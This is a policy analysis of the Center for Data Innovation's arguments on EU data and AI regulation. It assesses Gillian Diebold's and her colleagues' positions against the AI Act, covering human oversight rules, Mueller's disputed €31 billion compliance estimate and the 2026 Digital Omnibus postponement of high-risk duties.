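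There is no evidence that the filing influenced the Parliament's preamble, although their wording is close and the filing also linked a "data divide" to "social and economic inequalities". The Commission's draft already used the term "hard-to-reach" without defining it, and any careful reader could have noticed the gap. The European Disability Forum, which the filing cites, had raised the lack of data on disabled people in May 2021, more than a year before Diebold published her report on the data divide. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a note on the deal, attributes the definition to the Parliament's call for better coverage.

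The definition has limited practical effect. Countries must monitor how completely their figures cover hard-to-reach groups, and the Commission can launch studies of better methods. For people with disabilities, the filing's main example, the law provides for studies of possible data sources and encourages separate figures. The Parliament's employment committee had wanted countries to break down population data by disability as well as age and gender, but the final law requires this only for age and sex.

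The new rules partly keep other features that the filing praised. A homeless person with no usual residence now counts as living wherever he or she is on the reference date. Authorities must share data that are not confidential, such as totals for a region, but sharing confidential or personal data is voluntary and needs a justification each time. The Commission can still ask for extra datasets, but its requests cannot cover a period before 2030 or force a country to run a new survey. According to the Council of the EU, negotiators also removed half-yearly figures and annual data on people's social and economic characteristics because they judged the burden on statistical offices too great. The rules apply from 2028.

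The final law is also relevant to Diebold's case against the GDPR, because any sharing of personal data under it must use privacy technology that respects purpose limitation and data minimisation, the two principles she wants to abandon. The EU is therefore trying to fill gaps in its data while keeping both principles. But statistical offices have advantages that a start-up lacks, including a legal right to use government records and special treatment for statistics under the GDPR. The example shows that the principles are compatible with some large-scale data collection, but it provides little evidence about commercial experiments.

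### Does the EU have a data production policy?

Six months after the filing, Diebold's comparison included a table with a column on data production. The entry is "Yes" for China and India and "No" for Singapore, the United Kingdom and the EU.

The answer for the EU is too harsh by the standard Diebold applied to India. Diebold gave India a "Yes" for a framework that "would create" a national dataset in fields such as health care and transport, so a proposal was enough. The EU also had a proposal, which would have required all 27 member states to produce regular, comparable data on population and housing. The Center had praised it for opening the way to new datasets.

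Diebold may have left official statistics out on purpose, since Britain and Singapore also count their populations and both get a "No". If so, the column records whether a government has a plan to create data of high economic value, and the EU's entry in 2023 is easier to defend. But her recommendation on data production includes avoiding "harmful data gaps", and she suggests that the public sector could fill some of them. The population regulation was an attempt to do that, so "In part" would have been a fairer entry.

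The EU has since moved closer to the policy Diebold wanted. In November 2025, the Commission presented a Data Union Strategy alongside the Digital Omnibus. The legal publisher Chambers and Partners says the strategy includes data labs, more work on the common European data spaces, and the development of synthetic data (artificial data that imitate real records) for fields where real data are scarce. Pedro Tavares and Gustavo Magalhães, writing for the think tank CEPA, describe the strategy as a move from "a posture of protection to one of production". The labs are meant to connect data holders with AI developers and turn disorganised records into material that start-ups can use.

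Tavares and Magalhães agree with Diebold that European regulation has held back the use of data, but they argue that many obstacles to sharing have little to do with privacy. Public bodies keep data in incompatible formats, update them unevenly and apply different rules on access, and loosening the GDPR would not fix these problems. In a Commission study they cite, more than 55 percent of public officials named inconsistent data standards and a lack of software connections as barriers to working with technology companies.

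## The AI Act: her own arguments and her colleagues'

In July 2023, while the EU was negotiating the final text of the AI Act, Gillian Diebold signed two texts on how governments should treat AI. She addressed both to American policymakers and did not compare her arguments with the Act. Her colleagues had been criticizing the Act directly since 2021, so their arguments are easily mistaken for hers.

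### Regulating uses instead of the technology

Diebold signed a filing on national AI priorities with Hodan Omaar and Sean Davis. In it, the Center for Data Innovation rejects popular comparisons between AI and dangerous objects. Some people wanted an international body for AI like those that set safety standards for civil aviation or monitor nuclear programmes. The signatories answer that AI is an ability, more like knowing nuclear physics or how to fly a plane. Governments control nuclear weapons but not the study of physics, and they license pilots without examining their brain activity. The signatories therefore argue that AI regulators should concentrate "on applications, not the technology itself".

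The analogy leaves out much of what governments do. They also control enriched uranium before anyone builds a weapon, and they certify aircraft designs as well as pilots. A trained AI model is more like an aircraft than a field of knowledge, since a company builds it, tests it and sells access to it. The analogy is an argument against regulating AI research itself, but it doesn't show that model developers should have no duties.

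Diebold's colleague Daniel Castro had made a simpler argument for the same policy five months earlier. In *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation*, Castro (2023) compared AI to a knife, whose risks depend on whether a chef, a soldier or a surgeon holds it. He argued that software for driving a car needs different rules from software for trading shares, even if the two use similar methods, and that a regulator who knows the industry is better placed to write them.

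Most of the AI Act follows this principle. Its tiers depend on what a system is for, so the same image-recognition method can carry strict duties when border guards use it and none when a games studio does. The Act is less tailored than Castro would like, because it applies one set of requirements to all the high-risk fields it lists.

The duties for general-purpose models are an exception to the principle, because they bind the developer however the model is later used. Developers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵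 arithmetic operations.

These duties were added late. According to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024), ChatGPT's popularity took EU legislators by surprise. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* explains that the original design worked badly for general-purpose models because it was based on each product having a single, well-defined purpose, while these models can turn out to have abilities their developers never planned.

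In early 2023, members of the European Parliament proposed classing text generators as high-risk. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro (2023) correctly objected that this departed from the bill's method of sorting systems by use. The final Act dropped that classification and instead has the separate duties for developers.

Whether the break was justified depends on who can find and fix a fault. Suppose a small firm builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of another company's model. A law that regulated only uses would hold the small firm responsible for biased rankings, although it cannot inspect the training data and may have little power to demand documents. Requiring the model's developer to share information therefore helps use-based regulation work. The duties on large-scale risk are harder to reconcile with Diebold's position,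 since they can apply before any specific application exists.

### A human in the loop

Diebold's other text, *The Department of Education Shouldn't Treat Human in the Loop as a Silver Bullet*, responds to a May 2023 report by the US Department of Education. The report told schools to keep a "human in the loop" whenever they use AI, meaning that a person takes part in or supervises what the system does. The department wanted AI to be like an electric bicycle, whose rider stays in control, and not like a robot vacuum. Diebold replied that people do oversee robot vacuums by deciding where and how the machines clean, and that helping them clean would defeat the purpose. She argued that some schoolwork is similar, and that an AI tutor that needed a person at every step would fail the children who have no adult at home to help with homework.

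This is a good objection to a rule that requires a person at every step. But the department wanted something looser, for teachers and learners to "retain their agency to decide what patterns mean". A teacher who reads a weekly summary and adjusts the tutor's settings might satisfy that.

The AI Act's rule is narrower than the department's. Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, and it requires developers to build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. Oversight must match the risk and the system's degree of autonomy, so the Act does not require a person to take part in every decision. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.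 ITIF overstated the rule when it summarised the 2021 draft as requiring "human oversight at all times".

The tutoring software that Diebold and Han described in *How AI Can Improve K-12 Education in the United States* (2022) may well be high-risk under the AI Act. It estimates what a student knows from right and wrong answers, then chooses the next topic or level of difficulty. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes in educational institutions, even if the results are used only to steer a student's learning. A school that ran such a tutor in its after-school programme would therefore probably be using a high-risk system. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, but never those that profile people, and a running estimate of a child's abilities looks like profiling. An app that parents buy for use at home is less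 likely to be high-risk, because the entry refers to institutions. A chatbot that answers homework questions without assessing anyone is also less likely to be high-risk.

Even a high-risk tutoring system could work alone all evening, as long as a responsible person could check how it was judging pupils and step in. Diebold and Han noted that tutoring systems already give teachers detailed information on each student's progress. The other high-risk duties, such as documentation and risk management, would be a heavier burden and could raise the system's price or keep small suppliers out of the market. Diebold's article does not discuss these costs.

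Her second example comes from Boston, where researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote an algorithm to plan school bus routes and start times. Officials had drawn up the old timetable by hand, and it gave poorer and minority students more than their share of early starts. The new one spread the better times equally across the major racial groups. According to the filing, the algorithm also cut 50 of 650 buses, $5 million in costs and 20,000 pounds of carbon emissions a day. The district dropped the new start times after parents protested.

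The Boston algorithm would probably not be high-risk under the AI Act. It set timetables for whole schools and did not admit, place or grade individual students, and Annex III does not list bus planning. It might not meet the Act's definition of AI, since it was an optimisation program that searched for the best timetable under conditions people had set.

Boston is also weak evidence against human oversight, because public opposition, rather than an oversight rule, stopped the plan. In the filing, Diebold and her co-signatories drew a different lesson, writing that such systems gain legitimacy through community engagement. They quoted researchers who thought the algorithm could have let the public choose among several trade-offs. This supports Diebold's view that people belong at the setup stage, but not her article's recommendation that policymakers stop favouring human involvement.

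### The case against precaution

Benjamin Mueller, Patrick Grady, Kir Nuthi and Daniel Castro wrote the Center's main criticisms of the AI Act. All four object to what the Center and its parent institute, ITIF, call precautionary regulation. ITIF's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines the precautionary principle as the belief that "it's better to be safe than sorry". ITIF prefers an "innovation principle", which holds that most innovations are beneficial and carry little risk, so governments should deal with specific problems if they occur.

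The European Commission uses the term more narrowly. Its guidance from 2000 lets officials act before the science is certain, but their measures must be proportionate, take account of costs and benefits, and remain open to revision. The AI Act is precautionary in ITIF's sense, because developers of high-risk systems must meet its requirements before anyone has been harmed. But its tiers match duties to risk, in line with the Commission's guidance. Emotional AI's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies* calls the choice between innovation and precaution a false one, with the 2021 draft as its example.

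Mueller told Tech Monitor that there was "no urgent need to rush to regulate", since EU law already prohibited discrimination and protected workers, and legislators could respond to the evidence if those laws proved unsuitable for AI. Waiting works well when harm is visible and easy to repair, but less well for hiring software, because rejected applicants may never learn that a program was at fault. Legislators might then never see the evidence Mueller wanted.

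### Mueller's cost estimate

The Center's best-known criticism of the Act is Mueller's estimate of its cost. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, he forecast that compliance would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years, and that AI investment would fall by almost 20 percent. A small business with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, or about 40 percent of its profits. Mueller presented the total as an underestimate because it left out lost productivity and the departure of entrepreneurs.

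Mueller took his inputs from a cost study written for the Commission by two consultancies and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. In September 2021, CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* called his total grossly exaggerated. The cost study had estimated that compliance would add 17 percent to the cost of a high-risk system if its developer did not already meet any of the requirements. Mueller had apparently applied the 17 percent to all AI investment in Europe, although CEPS had assumed that only 10 percent of systems would be high-risk.

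The arithmetic supports CEPS. ISACA's *The Potential Impact of the European Commission’s Proposed AI Act on SMEs*, which also applies the 17 percent to all AI investment, gives the study's forecast: investment would rise from €16 billion in 2021 to about €66 billion in 2025. If it grew at a steady rate, the five years would add up to about €184 billion, and 17 percent of that is €31 billion. The total changes a great deal with the share of investment that goes to high-risk systems:

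| Share of AI investment that is high-risk | Cost over five years | Where the share comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | €31 billion | Implied by Mueller's total |
| 35 percent | €11 billion | Mueller's estimate of the part of the economy exposed to the Act |
| 10 percent | €3 billion | Assumption by CEPS |

All three results are still too high if some developers already test their systems for accuracy or keep good records, which CEPS considered a safe assumption. They also include costs from 2021 onward, although Tech Monitor reported at the time that the Act was unlikely to become law before 2023.

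Mueller replied that the Commission had picked its 10 percent arbitrarily and that regulators could lengthen the high-risk list. He had reached 35 percent by adding up whole sectors, including education, health and finance, but CEPS pointed out that the Act lists particular applications within sectors. In education, the 2021 draft covered only systems that assess students or decide who gets access to education, so a university's heating controls would not count as high-risk.

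The figure for small firms has a firmer basis. CEPS estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system (documented procedures for controlling how it develops and checks its products) and €71,400 a year to maintain it. Adding the upper figure to the first year's maintenance gives roughly €400,000. CEPS agreed that these were "relevant costs, especially for SMEs", but only a developer of high-risk AI with no such system would pay them in full. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that such a case would be truly exceptional, because most of the companies concerned already had a system under product safety law.

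Mueller gave two replies to the claim that companies already did much of what the Act required. The first was that, if so, the law was hardly necessary. That doesn't follow, because a law can target the minority of companies that wouldn't otherwise meet its requirements, though existing compliance does reduce the law's benefits as well as its costs. His second reply was better. He said that companies with quality systems tend to be established ones, so the cost falls on newcomers. Research on the GDPR has found a similar burden on small firms.

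People kept citing the figures after the rebuttal. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wrote in a 2022 paper that a quality system costs "at least €400,000" and would cut an average smaller firm's profits by 40 percent. Mueller had given €400,000 as a maximum. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, published in late 2025 or later, still has the total in its headline. The Center for Data Innovation complained that its critics had denied the "common-sense notion" that complex laws raise the cost of doing business. CEPS had not denied this, and had produced the 17 percent estimate itself.

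### The criticisms of 2023

In April 2023, the Center's Grady and Nuthi (2023) argued in *The EU Should Learn From How the UK Regulates AI* that the EU should not rush into new AI laws and should have each sector's regulators apply existing ones, as the British government planned to do. They repeated the claim that the EU treats entire sectors as high-risk, which CEPS had corrected nineteen months earlier. They also wrote that a supranational authority would enforce the rules, although the draft Act gave most enforcement to national authorities.

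They had better evidence on how many systems the Act would cover. The Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI uses to be high-risk. Grady and Nuthi cited a study that found 18 percent of systems were clearly high-risk and another 40 percent might be. Mueller's method would give a cost of nearly €6 billion over five years at 18 percent, and about €18 billion if all the doubtful cases counted too. The 40 percent is a sign of vague drafting more than of excessive breadth. Vague drafting also adds costs, because a company that cannot tell whether it is covered has to pay for legal advice either way.

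The Center's position on what to regulate was not entirely consistent. In ITIF's *The AI Act Should Be Technology-Neutral* (2023), Grady argued that the Act covered far too many systems and should have addressed concerns specific to machine learning that people cannot interpret. That approach would regulate systems partly by how they work, whereas Castro and Diebold wanted rules based on what systems do.

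In their report on tech panics, Grady and Castro ask governments to pause any law aimed at generative AI. They describe a cycle in which fear of a new technology rises, peaks and fades as people get used to it, and illustrate it with printed books, recorded sound and films. Critics once blamed novels for suicides and jazz for tooth decay. But Grady and Castro chose technologies whose critics were mostly wrong. Doctors gave early and accurate warnings about leaded petrol, and that example would suggest a different policy. Grady and Castro also want governments to wait for the last stage of the cycle, when the public has moved on, but a technology that really was dangerous might never reach that stage.

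Castro (2023) also worried about imitation, warning in *U.S. Policymakers Should Learn From Countries Choosing Not to Regulate AI* that Europe and China together were giving Americans the false impression that new AI laws were inevitable.

### The adopted Act and the delay of 2026

The Act the EU adopted in 2024 addressed some of these objections. Grady and Nuthi had called the draft's demand for "error-free" data impractical. According to the law firm CMS, the final Article 10 requires only that data be "sufficiently representative" and, to the best extent possible, free of errors. Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of AI and added the exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk. They kept the duties for high-risk systems, which most developers would have had to meet from August 2026.

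In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those duties as part of the Digital Omnibus, and the amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. Lawmakers also used the amendment to tighten the Act by banning AI apps that make fake nude images of people.

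The Commission's main reason was that standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that specify how developers can meet the Act's general requirements, and some member states had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce those requirements. The Commission also wanted to reduce costs for business. This goal overlaps with the Center's complaints about burdens, but there is no evidence that Diebold's work influenced the change. Lawmakers postponed the duties that depend on a system's use, which come closest to what she recommended, and left the duties for general-purpose models in force.

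Digital rights groups opposed the package as a retreat from protections the EU had only just adopted. The EU's data protection authorities supported simpler rules in a joint opinion of January 2026 but were concerned about the delay. They also objected to a plan to stop registering systems that developers had judged exempt from the high-risk duties, because outsiders would struggle to check those judgments without a public record.

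Recent evidence on costs comes mostly from companies' expectations. The Parliament Magazine's article cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association, an industry group, which estimates annual costs at €300,000, with more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. That is close to Mueller's figure for a single small firm, though his was largely a one-off cost. The association's members would benefit from lighter rules, so the estimate needs independent confirmation.

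*Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a study from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, recommends more precise rules and clearer responsibilities, and states that simplification "does not mean deregulation". A 2025 policy brief with the same title reports that companies working on high-risk systems struggle to get the information they need to comply, particularly when they build on open-source models. Better information from model developers would help them more than a later deadline, which would only give them more time to look for it.

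Nobody can yet measure what the high-risk duties cost in practice, because no company has had to comply with them. So the €10.9 billion a year that Mueller predicted for 2025 could not have arisen by then, however broadly the Act applies.
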